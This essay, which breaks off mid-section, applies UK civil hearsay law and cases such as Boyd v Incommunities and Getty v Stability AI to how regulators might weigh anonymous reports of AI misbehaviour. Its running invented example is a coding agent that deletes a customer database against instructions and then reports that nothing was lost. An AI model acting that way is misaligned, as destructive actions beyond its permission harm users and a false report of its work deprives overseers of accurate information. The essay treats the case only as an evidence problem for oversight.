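# Weighing unverified reports of AI misbehaviour: what UK hearsay rules on anonymous witnesses suggest

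## Hearsay, the civil standard and third-party reports of AI misbehaviour

Hearsay is a statement made outside the witness box that a party offers as evidence that its contents are true. Civil courts in the United Kingdom admit hearsay, including anonymous hearsay, and then decide how much weight to give it. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face similar material when users, employees, researchers and journalists report, to them or to the public, that an AI system misbehaved. Often the official reading a report cannot find out who wrote it, let alone question them. Officials can borrow from the courts' method, though parts of it do not work outside the courtroom.

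The database report is an invented example. An anonymous user of a public forum posts a screenshot and says that a colleague's coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software for its user) deleted a customer database against instructions, then reported that nothing was lost. The post appears two days after the event and names the product but not the version. An official at a regulator has to decide how much weight, if any, to give it.

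### What makes the post hearsay

The *Civil Evidence Act 1995* sets out the rules for England and Wales. Under section 1, a statement is hearsay if it was made outside oral evidence in the proceedings and a party relies on it "as evidence of the matters stated". Section 13 defines "statement" as any representation of fact or opinion, "however made", which covers a forum post with a picture attached as well as a letter.

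The database report meets both conditions. Its author typed it on a forum, and an official who concluded from it that the agent deleted the database would be relying on its truth. The second condition depends on how the words are used, so the same words can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another. *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a man on trial for handling stolen goods who testifies about what his supplier told him of their origin. His testimony is evidence of what the supplier said, but not of where the goods came from.

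The agent's closing message in the screenshot resembles the supplier's words. The complaint is that the agent produced the message and that it was false, so nobody is offering it to prove that the data survived. But the official has to trust the poster's claim that the screenshot shows a real exchange, and that claim is hearsay.

The post is also second-hand hearsay. Section 13 of the Act defines the "original statement" as the underlying statement, "if any", by a person with personal knowledge of the fact. Nothing in the post suggests that its author watched the deletion. The colleague did, so the original statement is whatever the colleague told the poster. The words "if any" are apt here, because the official cannot tell whether the colleague said anything of the kind, or whether there is a colleague. Section 1 covers hearsay "of whatever degree", so the extra step does not take the post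 outside the rule, but it matters later when somebody has to judge how good the evidence is.

### What cross-examination is for

A witness who testifies in person faces cross-examination, or questioning by the side that the evidence harms. A statement is untested when its maker has not been cross-examined. The Law Commission lists the defects that cross-examination should bring out. The speaker may have no personal knowledge of the event, may have misperceived it, may misremember it, may describe it ambiguously, or may be insincere, whether by lying or through an unnoticed bias. Choo (2013), in *Criminal Hearsay in England and Wales*, shortens the list to perception, memory, sincerity and the ability to communicate clearly.

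Each of these has an obvious form in the database report:

- **Perception:** the colleague may have been looking at an empty test copy and taken it for the live database.
- **Memory:** two days on, the colleague may have the order of events wrong, so that an instruction to leave the data alone in fact came after the deletion.
- **Ambiguity:** "deleted" could mean that the records are gone for good, or that someone restored them from a backup within the hour. "Against instructions" could refer to an express ban or to something the colleague thought went without saying.
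- **Sincerity:** the poster may work for a competitor, or may be covering for a colleague who typed the fatal command.

A barrister could go through all this in ten minutes with the colleague in the witness box. Lord Hutchinson of Lullington made the point in a 1987 House of Lords debate that the Law Commission quotes. He imagined a letter whose writer claims to have seen, through a window, a man threatening his wife with a knife. He asked how the writer knew that it was the wife, or that it was a knife, questions that nobody can put to the writer when the court has only the letter.

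Lawyers disagree about how well cross-examination uncovers the truth. The American treatise writer John Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The Australian Law Reform Commission reviewed the research and judged cross-examination "arguably the poorest of the techniques employed" in common law courts for getting accurate testimony. The Law Commission presents both views and adds a finding from psychology that people give more accurate accounts when they tell the story freely than when they answer direct or leading questions. Observers who try to spot a liar by manner alone do little better than chance. Choo notes that if the traditional tests are weaker than lawyers assumed, live testimony as a class may not be much better than hearsay.

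How much a court loses by not questioning the speaker depends on what the parties dispute. In *Hovell*, a New Zealand case that the Law Commission discusses, an 82-year-old woman gave a statement about a rape and died of natural causes before the trial. The only dispute was over who had attacked her, and she had said that she could not have recognised the man even the next day. The Court of Appeal admitted her statement because questioning her could not have helped to identify the attacker. The lack of questioning matters more for at least parts of the database report. If the developer accepts that the deletion happened and disputes only that anyone had told the agent to leave the database alone, the colleague's answers are the missing evidence. The Commission's provisional view was that the lack of cross-examination is the best objection to hearsay, but that it does not hold for all hearsay.

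Cross-examination also protects the witness. In *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023), a travel company did not cross-examine a holidaymaker's expert witness at trial, then attacked his report in its closing submissions. The UK Supreme Court held that a party must, as a general rule, cross-examine a witness whose evidence on a material point it wants the judge to reject. This gives the witness a chance to explain or clarify the evidence and lets the judge assess it properly. There are exceptions, for instance where the evidence is manifestly unbelievable. If an official cannot reach the person who wrote the database report, believing it means relying on an untested accusation, and dismissing it as a hoax means rejecting an account that the writer had no chance to defend.

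### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all. Weight is how far, if at all, admitted evidence moves the court towards a conclusion. The old hearsay rule made hearsay statements inadmissible. Section 1(1) of the 1995 Act ended that for civil cases by providing that evidence "shall not be excluded on the ground that it is hearsay". Section 14 preserves other grounds of exclusion, and section 5 bars a statement if someone shows that its maker was not competent to be a witness. Otherwise the court admits the statement and decides how much weight to give it.

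Section 4(1) governs that argument. In estimating the "weight (if any)" of hearsay, the court must have regard to any circumstances that reasonably support an inference about its reliability. Section 4(2) then names six matters that the court may consider in particular, the section 4 factors:

- (a) whether the party relying on the statement could reasonably and practicably have brought its maker to court;
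- (b) whether the maker spoke or wrote at the time of the events;
- (c) whether the evidence is multiple hearsay, one person repeating another;
- (d) whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent;
- (e) whether the statement is an edited account, or one that its maker produced with somebody else or for a particular purpose;
- (f) whether the circumstances suggest that someone is trying to stop the court from evaluating the weight properly.

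The Act lets the court decide how much weight to give hearsay, although many believe it prescribes little or none. The words "if any" allow a court to give a statement no weight but do not require it to. The inference under section 4(1) is about "the reliability or otherwise" of the evidence, so it can count for or against a statement. The same factors that favour a first-hand statement, written down on the spot by someone with no motive to mislead, count against a late and partisan rumour. The six listed factors are only examples, because section 4(1) covers "any circumstances".

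The belief may come partly from criminal law, where judges and reformers did say that hearsay should generally get less weight. The Law Commission quotes the Royal Commission on Criminal Justice, which thought in 1993 that a court should in general place "rather less weight" on a statement because it is hearsay. It also quotes a trial judge who told a jury that they "cannot possibly pay as much attention" to a dead witness's statement as to anybody else's evidence. Parliament put no such statement into section 4 of the 1995 Act. The Act's position is closer to that of the Criminal Law Revision Committee, which accepted in 1972 that untested evidence may well be less reliable but still wrote that there is "some hearsay evidence which would rightly convince anybody".

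### Notice, and the right to call the absent witness

Because the Act admits hearsay, it also gives the other parties some protection. Under section 2, a party who plans to use hearsay must give them reasonable and practicable notice, and further particulars if they ask. *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, which govern civil litigation in England and Wales, set out the details for trials. The notice must identify the evidence, state that the party proposes to rely on it, and explain why the witness will not attend. The party must serve it no later than the last date for serving witness statements, and if the evidence is in a document, any other party may ask for a copy. A litigant relying on the database report would have to hand over the post and admit that they do not know who wrote it.

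Breach of the duty does not make the evidence inadmissible. Under section 2(4) of the Act, the court may respond through costs or the conduct of the case, and may also treat the breach "as a matter adversely affecting the weight" of the evidence. This is the only matter that sections 1 to 4 expressly identify as reducing weight, and even this reduction is discretionary. It penalises the litigant for failing to notify an opponent, regardless of whether the speaker told the truth.

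Under section 3, if one party relies on a statement without calling its maker, any other party may, with the court's permission, call that person and cross-examine them as if the statement were testimony. Under the *Civil Procedure Rules*, the other party has 14 days from service of the notice to apply for permission. Section 5 lets the opponent attack an absent maker's credibility, for example by proving that the maker has said something inconsistent elsewhere. Both sections assume that the maker's name is known. A developer facing the database report has nobody to call, and can look for contradictions only in the account's other posts.

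Section 11 limits the Act to civil proceedings in which the strict rules of evidence apply. A regulator reading a forum post therefore has none of these duties, and would be choosing to apply the Act's method.

### Northern Ireland and Scotland

The *Civil Evidence (Northern Ireland) Order 1997* has the same definition of hearsay, the same phrase "weight (if any)" and the same six factors as the law in England and Wales, but no separate duty to give notice. Instead, a court weighing hearsay must consider whether the party relying on it gave notice and whether that notice was sufficient. The court may still choose whether to consider the six factors. If it lets another party call the absent maker of a statement, it may also adjourn so that party can investigate the statement or the maker's credibility.

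The *Civil Evidence (Scotland) Act 1988* predates the English Act and has no list of factors. Section 2 makes hearsay admissible and allows a court to find a fact proved by it if the evidence satisfies the court. Section 1 abolishes the general requirement of corroboration, which meant that a fact needed support from a second source. Together, the two sections let a Scottish civil court base a conclusion on a single hearsay statement in most kinds of case. The Scottish Act also applies more widely than the English one, covering tribunals and inquiries unless they have their own evidence rules.

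### The civil standard

The civil standard is proof on the balance of probabilities, which means that the fact is more likely than not. In *TUI v Griffiths*, Mr Griffiths had fallen ill at an all-inclusive hotel in Turkey, and the trial judge held that he had not shown that the hotel's food and drink more likely than not caused his illness. TUI had complained that his expert did not expressly rule out other causes. The Supreme Court considered the same expert report together with the judge's other findings and held that he had proved his case. A court gives weight to each piece of evidence separately, but applies the standard to the disputed fact once all the evidence is in. A post can therefore carry real weight without bringing the fact up to the standard, and even a post of modest weight can be enough if other evidence has already brought the fact close.

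### The reports a regulator receives

A third-party report is an account of an AI system's conduct from someone other than its developer or the regulator. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) say that those who may submit one include users, victims of harm, outside individuals and organisations, and industry employees. They also cite, as a real harm from AI, a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, so the database report is not far-fetched.

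The kinds of report differ in what an official can do with them. Public posts like the database report often include a transcript (a log, shared link or screenshot of an exchange with the AI system) and are often anonymous. People who complain directly to the regulator usually describe their own experience and leave an address, so the evidence is first-hand and the official can write back. Insiders, who work for the developer or for a company that uses the system, may know far more than any user, but they have the most to lose if their names get out. Researchers publish findings under their own names and describe their methods, so others can repeat the test. A press story has a named journalist and, quite often, a source whom only the journalist knows.

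Reports can also be based on other reports. Wei and Heim describe public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, that invite submissions from anyone, then filter and publish them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that searches the web for media reports of AI incidents. If a journalist wrote up the database report and the monitor then logged the story, the entry would be hearsay at fourth hand. It would look more official than the post but contain no new observation. Reports can also reach a regulator through the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a way to report incidents.

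Regulators have good reason to want this material despite its defects. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, in which reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. But Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, expect supervisors to receive more risk and incident reports than they can handle. Officials will have to decide which reports to examine further, usually before anyone has checked them.

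Wei and Heim call reporting open when anyone can know who the reporter is, confidential when only the body that takes the report knows, and anonymous when nobody knows. In legal usage, by contrast, an anonymous witness is one whose name the court or the other side withholds from the accused, although whoever took the statement knows it. This is roughly what Wei and Heim call confidential, and an example is an insider who gives a regulator her name and asks it to keep the name from her employer. An unidentified witness is one whose identity nobody in the case knows, such as whoever wrote the database report.

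## How English courts have weighed anonymous witnesses

In 2013 the Court of Appeal had to decide how far a judge could rely on evidence from neighbours who refused to give their names. John Boyd rented a house in Bradford from Incommunities, a social landlord, which sought to evict him on grounds of £2,989.58 of unpaid rent, nuisance to the neighbours between January and November 2010, and use of the house as a drugs den that December. The evidence of nuisance came from three residents whose names Boyd never learned. In *Boyd v Incommunities Ltd*, Lord Justice Tomlinson (2013) described how the landlord obtained their statements and how the trial judge assessed them without hearing from the residents.

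### Three neighbours in Bradford

Neal Wells, the landlord's tenancy enforcement officer, knocked on doors in the area with a plain-clothes police officer. They asked residents whether they had had trouble with anti-social behaviour, without mentioning Boyd or his house. Wells testified that the residents "all seemed to know straight away" what to tell him, and that all of them were afraid of Boyd. Three residents signed statements as Witnesses A, B and C on condition that the landlord withheld their names. Wells knew who they were, so they were anonymous rather than unidentified.

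Witness A described Boyd and his partner coming to the door to ask for money, callers banging on Boyd's door at all hours, and Boyd running about on the shared green waving his arms. Witness B had seen one of Boyd's visitors sniff the ground like a dog, and had often seen Boyd pester people at a bus stop. Witness C had refused when Boyd asked for £30 on the doorstep.

At the trial, Boyd's barrister could not question the neighbours, but he questioned Wells at length about how Wells had approached them and why nobody had complained at the time. Wells replied that people are often too frightened to report a neighbour. The landlord's barrister told the appeal judges that it is good practice to attach anonymous statements to the statement of an officer who will come to court. The other side can then ask the officer how the statements came about, although the officer cannot say whether they are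 true.

The judge also had Boyd's own account. He called the three witnesses fictitious and denied their allegations one by one. But he admitted that he and his partner had a drug problem that their benefits could not pay for, that he had committed two thefts in the period, and that his behaviour had been unpredictable. According to the judge's note, he then said that the statements were not made up and that "bits are true".

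The trial judge, Recorder Salter, said that hearsay called for caution. He considered the live testimony first, then the three neighbours' hearsay evidence. He thought their fear was reasonable because Boyd had 22 convictions for 67 offences, including intimidating a witness or juror. All three had complained of begging, and Boyd had suggested no reason for them to lie. Salter found eight incidents of nuisance proved on the balance of probabilities.

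### The same witness on the drugs den

Salter reached the opposite result on the drugs den, where the landlord relied on Witness A alone. Drug users had certainly been in the house in December 2010, but Boyd was living in Winchester with his mother at the time and denied that he had let them in. Witness A claimed to know who had gone into the house. Salter pointed out that nobody could cross-examine Witness A about possible mistaken identity. He preferred Boyd's evidence and held that the landlord had not proved the allegation.

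A judge can rely on part of a witness's account without relying on the rest. Witness B, Witness C and Boyd's own admissions all supported Witness A's account of the nuisance. On the drugs den, the landlord had nothing to back up the identification, and an honest neighbour can easily mistake one visitor for another. Salter did not say how much weight he gave the identification, only that the landlord had not proved the allegation, so he may have given it a little or none. Landlords may fail to prove allegations like this more often than appeal judgments suggest, because a landlord who still wins the case on other grounds has little reason to appeal.

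### How the appeal court reviewed the judge

Boyd appealed against the finding of nuisance. The unpaid rent justified the eviction order even without that finding, and Salter had suspended the order for two years. But the finding could count against Boyd if the landlord later tried to enforce the order.

Salter had not mentioned the section 4 factors by name. Tomlinson held that he had nonetheless considered the substance of four of them:

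- **Absence from court (a) and attempts to prevent proper evaluation (f):** Boyd's record and the neighbours' fear explained why they stayed away, and showed that the landlord was not using hearsay to keep the judge from weighing the evidence properly.
- **Motive (d):** Boyd had offered no reason for the neighbours to lie.
- **Collaboration (e):** the three came from different households, and nobody had suggested that they knew each other.

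Salter had not discussed multiple hearsay, factor (c), although Witnesses A and B both repeated local talk that Boyd was dangerous. Tomlinson answered that Boyd's criminal record and Wells's evidence supported the talk. He did not separately discuss factor (b), the timing of the statements. The neighbours made their statements between January and May 2011, months after some of the events, and several entries in the list of proven incidents have no date. Tomlinson accepted Wells's explanation that frightened people do not complain while the man they fear still lives next door.

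Boyd's barrister also argued that the neighbours had invented the nuisance to get rid of Boyd once they heard about the drugs den. Tomlinson replied that the barrister could have put this to Wells at the trial but had not. The Supreme Court later made a similar point in *TUI v Griffiths* about giving a witness the chance to answer.

The statements have another weakness, which Tomlinson did not discuss. Witnesses A and B explain their fear in almost identical sentences, and Witnesses A and C offer to support court action in nearly the same words. Most likely, one person drafted all three statements, which is ordinary practice in litigation, so the similar wording adds nothing to the case against Boyd. Wells said only that the residents were not "all immediately known to each other", so some of them may have been acquainted.

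The court dismissed the appeal because Salter's findings were "well within the ambit of reasonable decision making". Under that test, the court decides whether a judge was entitled to reach a conclusion, so a more sceptical judge who heard the same evidence and found the nuisance unproved might also have been upheld on appeal.

### Rumour and delay in housing cases

The court in *Boyd* built on two earlier housing cases. In *Solon v James* (2004), a housing association accused a family of anti-social behaviour. It called some witnesses, but also relied on statements from named people who did not attend and from others who were too frightened to come to court or let the tenants know their names. Housing Today's *Solon South West HA v James* summarises the appeal, which the tenants lost. The Court of Appeal noted that the tenants had never applied to have the named witnesses brought to court.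 It also held that there was clear evidence of the anonymous witnesses' fear, and that the trial judge had used their statements to support live testimony without giving them excessive weight.

*Housing Today* drew the lesson that hearsay should supplement direct evidence, not replace it. *Boyd* went further, because no neighbour testified and Wells had seen none of the incidents himself. The only live evidence about Boyd's conduct came from Boyd.

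In the more cautionary case of *Moat Housing v Harris* (2005), a housing association accused a mother of four and her children's father of anti-social behaviour, using both live witnesses and a large amount of hearsay. The trial judge ordered the mother out of her home and banned both parents from the area for four years. According to Building's *Moat Housing Group v Hartless*, the Court of Appeal held that the judge had overlooked the family's interest in keeping the home, the lack of earlier complaints from Moat, and its failure to treat eviction as a last resort.

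In a passage Tomlinson quotes from that case, Lord Justice Brooke agreed with counsel that "rumours abound in a small housing estate", and added that a judge finds it much harder to get at the truth when the original speaker does not come to court. If ten residents repeat one rumour, their statements may all rest on one observation, or on none.

Brooke also asked for several things from landlords:

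- They should tell a tenant about complaints when they arrive, so that the tenant does not first hear of them in court many months later.
- They should give convincing direct evidence of why they could not reasonably bring the original speaker to court.
- Where a story has passed through several people, they should trace its route as far as they can.

He advised judges to refer to the section 4 factors in their judgments. He also suggested that the judge in *Moat* might have done better to start with the live evidence, as Salter later did in Bradford.

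Practitioners have remarked that this advice differs from what happens in court. Alexander Bastin, a barrister, complained of a "somewhat casual approach" to hearsay in eviction cases. Karl Anders, a housing litigator commenting on *Boyd*, wrote that courts very rarely give hearsay as much weight as evidence from named witnesses who attend the trial. He may well be right about outcomes, but section 4 does not require courts to give hearsay less weight.

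### A motorist who left no name

In all the housing cases, somebody on the landlord's side could have named the frightened witnesses, but in *Welsh v Stokes* (2007) nobody knew who the witness was. A passing motorist saw a horse rear and throw its rider on a road. He described the accident to a second motorist, who had not seen it, and left without giving his name or address. The second motorist testified to what he had been told, which was the court's only evidence of how the accident happened. The rider lost her claim that the stables had been careless, but won under the Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of an animal liable without fault.

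The stables appealed and lost. According to the case summary *Welsh v Stokes and Another*, the trial judge had considered each of the section 4 factors. *Master Bronte Brown & Miss Lacey Brown v Mr Cosmin Sestras* (39 Essex Chambers, 2023) quotes the main passage of Lord Justice Dyson's judgment. Dyson accepted that holding a defendant liable on hearsay alone can be so unfair that a court should give the hearsay little or no weight. He wrote that the section 4 factors "will point the way, but will not necessarily be determinative", and that a court must be particularly careful when a whole case depends on hearsay. But he knew of no rule of law that stopped a court from giving weight to a statement merely because no other evidence supported it and the opponent could not test it.

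Dyson also compared the unfairness to each side. The stables faced evidence that they could not challenge directly, but if the court ignored it, the rider was bound to lose. The rider's need for the evidence is a reason to reject a fixed rule that such evidence gets no weight, but it doesn't make it more likely that the horse reared. The better reasons to believe the motorist are that he saw the accident himself, described it while still at the scene, and, as a passing driver, had no obvious stake in who pays for it.

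Tomlinson relied on *Welsh* six years later in *Boyd*. He saw "no difference in principle" between an unidentified witness and one who withholds their name out of fear, though he added that courts must look carefully at the reasons for wanting anonymity. In practice the difference can be large, because the landlord in *Boyd* could have gone back to its witnesses with more questions, which the rider in *Welsh* could not do.

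### A registration number that matched

*Brown v Sestras* (2023) also depended on a stranger's account, but this one included a detail that others could check. In July 2017 a dark car cut in front of a family's Peugeot on the A10, a main road in Hertfordshire, and did not stop. The Peugeot's driver lost control, and her nine-year-old son suffered a severe brain injury. Soon afterwards an anonymous caller told the police that he had followed the dark car, and gave them its registration number.

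The registration number belonged to a black Mercedes owned by a Mr Sestras, who said he knew nothing about the accident. *Brown v Sestras* (Crown Office Chambers, 2023) lists the evidence against him. The others in the Peugeot had given descriptions that fitted Sestras, his wife and his car. A number-plate camera had recorded the car, so he had to concede that he was on the A10 at roughly the right time. He and his passengers gave inconsistent and unconvincing evidence. According to 39 Essex Chambers, which had a barrister on the winning side, a child in the back of the Peugeot had noticed an upright bonnet mascot, tinted rear windows and a front-seat passenger with a silver iPhone.

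Only the caller had given a registration number. The camera could not show how Sestras had driven, and the family could not have found him from their description of the car. But an invented or misread number would probably have led to a different kind of car, or to one that was nowhere near the A10 that day. Judge Howells rejected the idea that Sestras was the victim of a run of unlucky coincidences. She found that he was the driver and had lied about it.

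### A named witness who disowned his statement

Knowing who made a statement can add little to its reliability, as the example of Gavin Burrows, a former private investigator, shows. Seven claimants, including Prince Harry and Elton John, sued Associated Newspapers, the publisher of the *Daily Mail*, for obtaining private information unlawfully. Several of them relied heavily on a statement from August 2021, apparently signed by Burrows, saying that one of the publisher's journalists had commissioned unlawful work from him. By September 2025 Burrows denied this, and also denied signing various statements the claimants relied on.

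The claimants in *Baroness Lawrence of Clarendon OBE & Ors v Associated Newspapers Limited* knew that Burrows had turned against them. Mr Justice Nicklin (2026) noted that they could have summoned him as a witness but chose to use his 2021 statement as hearsay. The publisher obtained permission to cross-examine him. By then he was abroad, would not say where, and told the court that he feared for his safety. He offered to testify by video link, and Nicklin agreed. The judge accepted that live evidence in court is ordinarily better, but without the link there would have been no oral evidence from Burrows.

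In a second ruling two weeks later, Nicklin refused to let the claimants add ten more documents recording things that Burrows had said. They had possessed most of the documents when they served their hearsay notice and had deliberately left them out, and the publisher had prepared its defence on that basis. Nicklin allowed them to call Burrows as their own witness, on strict conditions. If they did, they would lose the right to rely on the hearsay statements covered by their notice, and would have only what Burrows said in the witness box in their place.

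On 7 July 2026 Nicklin dismissed every claim. *Prince Harry privacy trial judgment* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that he did not accept the 2021 statement as reliable and held that the claimants had not proved that Burrows produced it. Solicitors Journal's *Lawrence and others v Associated Newspapers* adds that he thought Burrows's evidence too badly undermined to support any disputed finding without independent corroboration. This is consistent with *Welsh v Stokes*, where Dyson ruled out a general requirement of corroboration, because Nicklin was assessing one witness who had contradicted himself about the central facts.

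The seriousness of the accusations also worked against the claimants. The High Court's official summary, *Various Claimants -v- Associated Newspapers Limited* (2026), explains that the civil standard still applied, but that a court needs more convincing evidence to find a serious and unlikely allegation proved. A court needs less persuading that a horse reared or that a drug user begged from his neighbours than it did in *Lawrence*, where the claimants alleged dishonesty and crime by journalists who came to court and denied it.

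Knowing Burrows's name helped the publisher because lawyers could find him, obtain his denial and dispute the signature. If the August 2021 statement had come from an unidentified source, the publisher would have found it much harder to discover what was wrong with it.

### Criminal trials and the right to a fair hearing

Criminal courts have been far less willing to accept witnesses whom the accused cannot identify. In *R v Davis* (2008) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a murder trial had been unfair because key witnesses had testified under false names, behind screens and with disguised voices, and the defence could not ask them anything that might reveal who they were. Parliament quickly passed the Criminal Evidence (Witness Anonymity) Act 2008, then replaced it with similar provisions in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. A criminal court can now let a witness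 testify anonymously if it is satisfied, among other things, that the trial will still be fair. The witness must still come to court and answer questions, which none of Boyd's neighbours did.

Section 116 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets a criminal court admit statements from people who are dead, missing or too frightened to testify, but only if the court is satisfied about who they are. The unidentified motorist in *Welsh v Stokes* would have failed that test. The Act has other routes to admission, including a general one based on the interests of justice, but courts restrict its use too. *Bruce McEwan v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2007), a case note from the criminal lawyers' association LCCSA, reports a High Court ruling that magistrates should not have admitted a witness statement under this general route. They had given too little thought to how badly the defence would suffer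 from being unable to challenge the witness.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees criminal and civil defendants a fair trial, and it expressly gives people charged with a crime the right to question the witnesses against them. *R v Horncastle*, a 2009 Supreme Court judgment, sets out a rule from the European Court of Human Rights that a conviction is unfair if it rests solely or decisively on statements from someone the accused never had a chance to question. The Supreme Court declined to apply the rule in that case, and in 2011 the European Court accepted that such a conviction is not always unfair. If civil courts had applied the rule strictly, the rider in *Welsh* would have lost, because the motorist's account was her only evidence of how she fell.

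Boyd's barrister argued on appeal that giving weight to the accusers' statements was unfair under Article 6, because Boyd did not know who they were and could not test what they said. The barrister pointed out that *Davis* had ended a similar practice in criminal trials and that civil courts lacked the safeguards of the 2008 Act. He conceded that the Civil Evidence Act was compatible with Article 6 and that considering the section 4 factors properly might be enough for a fair trial, but he argued that Salter had not done so.

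That concession let the court answer the Article 6 argument by examining Salter's reasoning. Tomlinson concluded that Salter had weighed the evidence properly, which answered most of the objection. Tomlinson added that the Court of Appeal had approved the use of anonymous hearsay in this type of case at least twice before, and in *Solon* the court had found no breach of the tenants' right to a fair trial.

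The barrister also tried to argue that civil courts have no power to admit anonymous evidence. The court refused to hear the point because he had not raised it at the trial or in his written grounds of appeal, so *Boyd* did not settle it. Tomlinson accepted, though, that under the Act the maker of a statement would ordinarily be named.

### Why some of the evidence succeeded

Judges believed a motorist whom nobody could trace and disbelieved an investigator whose name was in the newspapers, so the cases do not divide by whether the speaker's name was known.

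Witness A and the caller in *Brown v Sestras* make a better comparison, because each linked a man to an event that he denied any connection with. Witness A gave an impression of somebody going into a house, and only questioning could have shown how good the view was or whether Witness A knew the person by sight. The police could look up the caller's number without speaking to him again, and the judge could also check it against the camera record and the family's descriptions. The loss of cross-examination does less damage when an untested statement contains a detail that others can verify.

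The opposing party's response also matters. Boyd admitted part of what his neighbours alleged, Sestras had to abandon his first position on where he had been, and the stables in *Welsh* could not produce another eyewitness. By contrast, the strongest evidence against Burrows's statement came from Burrows, and the judge preferred Boyd's denial of the drugs den allegation.

An anonymous witness may or may not be unrelated, meaning that they have no known tie to the parties or the other witnesses. Salter gave some credit to the three neighbours because they came from different households. Wells could check that because he had met them, but Boyd had to take Wells's word for it. Nobody can look directly for an unidentified witness's ties, so a court has to infer from the circumstances that there are none. The inference is fairly safe for a driver who happens to be passing when a horse rears. It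 is much weaker for the database report, whose author chose to post about the deletion and claims to be a colleague of the person whose agent caused it.

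## Anonymous user reports in Getty Images v Stability AI

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice had to decide what an AI model had produced for people who never came to court. Getty Images licenses photographs to businesses such as newspapers and advertisers. Every preview picture on its websites has a watermark, a grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock, and only paying customers get a copy without it. Stability AI, an English company, offers Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns a written request, or prompt, into a picture. Stability accepted that some of Getty's pictures were used to train the model, and that the model could reproduce the watermark on pictures it generated. Getty argued that reproducing the watermark infringed its trade marks.

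Much of Getty's evidence about ordinary use came from people whose names the court did not know. Some had posted on Reddit or on Hugging Face, where developers share models. The court knew them only by their usernames, if at all, and as far as the judgment shows, they were unidentified. Others had written to Getty, which knew their names but blacked them out, so they were anonymous witnesses.

By the trial, nobody disputed admissibility. Getty had served notices under the Civil Evidence Act for some of the documents, and the parties had agreed that the disclosed documents in the trial bundle could be evidence of the truth of their contents. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith still had to decide what the reports proved, and she did so without expressly going through the section 4 factors.

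### At least one user in the UK

Both sides agreed that, for each version of the model, Getty had to show on the balance of probabilities that at least one image generated in the UK had a Getty Images watermark and at least one had an iStock watermark. Smith treated this as a threshold question and considered the trade mark arguments only for the versions where Getty had shown this.

The versions needed separate answers because their developers had trained them on different sets of images and had used different filters to remove watermarked ones. Versions 1.1 to 1.4 (together, v1.x) came out in August 2022, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 followed in November and December. SD XL appeared in stages from April 2023, and v1.6, despite its number, came last, in about November 2023. An unofficial v1.5 from October 2022 was not part of the case, which caused Getty some trouble.

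It doesn't take much evidence to show that at least one user in the UK had seen a watermark. By October 2022, according to a press article in evidence, users of DreamStudio, Stability's own web service, had created more than 170 million images, so even a rare fault would have appeared many times. Stability had not pleaded that the number of watermarks was too small to matter. Smith could also be wrong about any one Reddit post and still be right that at least one UK user had seen a watermark. The official with the database report has to answer a harder question, because the complaint is about one deletion on one day.

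Stability had also conceded in opening that the number of watermarks on v1.x images was "non-trivial", and that some users of v2.1 had got them without trying. But in closing it argued that Getty had still not proved that any user in the UK had ever seen one. Smith gave the concessions considerable importance in her findings on v1.x and v2.x, so the case does not show what she would have found on the users' reports alone.

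A judge who reads a stranger's post about an AI system may also doubt that the system could do what the post describes. Smith had evidence on this from experts on both sides. Hany Farid, for Getty, and Thomas Brox, for Stability, agreed that Stable Diffusion does generate what looks like a Getty watermark, because it has memorised the mark from its training images.

### Ordinary prompts and a known version

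Getty attached an annex of users' images to its claim, including 26 that bore Getty Images watermarks. For many images in the annex, Getty could not say what prompt the user had typed or which model version had generated the image. It attributed five to v2.1, conceded that one of those was too blurred to help, and relied on the other four.

A Reddit user had posted one of the four images, which showed a musician, under the caption "getty images, really? Stable Diffusion 2.1". Another Reddit user had asked for a "photo of two girls hugging" and also got a watermark. The other two images came from someone who had asked for a Japanese temple garden and then posted feedback on Hugging Face in December 2022, about three weeks before Getty sued. That user reported that half the images had something like Getty's grey stamp on them, and that a trace of it remained even after an instruction to leave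 out text. The user also asked whether the developers could train it out of the next version.

These posts identified the model version, and the known prompts were short and plain. Brox accepted that the prompts had none of the features he would expect to make a watermark more likely. Smith saw no reason to doubt that the users had chosen them at random. This mattered because Stability argued that watermarks appeared only when somebody set out to produce them.

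Other Reddit users replied to the musician post with similar experiences. One called watermarks a common problem with version 2, another had often seen them when the prompt did not specify a style, and a third said that v1.x produced them too. Smith later listed these replies among her reasons for the finding on v2.x. The replies are good evidence that the poster was not alone, but they give little indication of how common the fault was, because people who have seen a watermark are more likely to reply than people who have not.

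For v1.x, Smith sometimes worked out the version from the date. On 27 August 2022, five days after the public release, a Reddit user posted four pictures of a factory made from a prompt that began with "vector art". One clearly had the iStock watermark and another seemed to. The user did not name a version, but v1.5 did not yet exist, so Smith inferred that the pictures came from v1.x. Another user tried the same prompt and also reported iStock logos, but on only one image when the prompt included extra words.

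Smith drew the same inference from a message that a user in the United States sent to Getty on 1 October 2022, a date that again ruled out v1.5. The user had found a prompt that put an iStock watermark on well over half the images, attached several of them, and asked whether it was legal to use them. An official could try this with the database report, which does not name a version but gives a rough date for the deletion. Comparing that date with the developer's release dates might narrow down the version, unless the company was still running an older one.

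Getty admitted that none of the posts came from a user known to be in the UK. Smith accepted them anyway, because neither expert had distinguished between countries and Stability gave no convincing reason why the model would behave differently in the UK. She could fill this gap from what she knew about the software, without knowing more about who wrote the posts.

### Images from an unknown source

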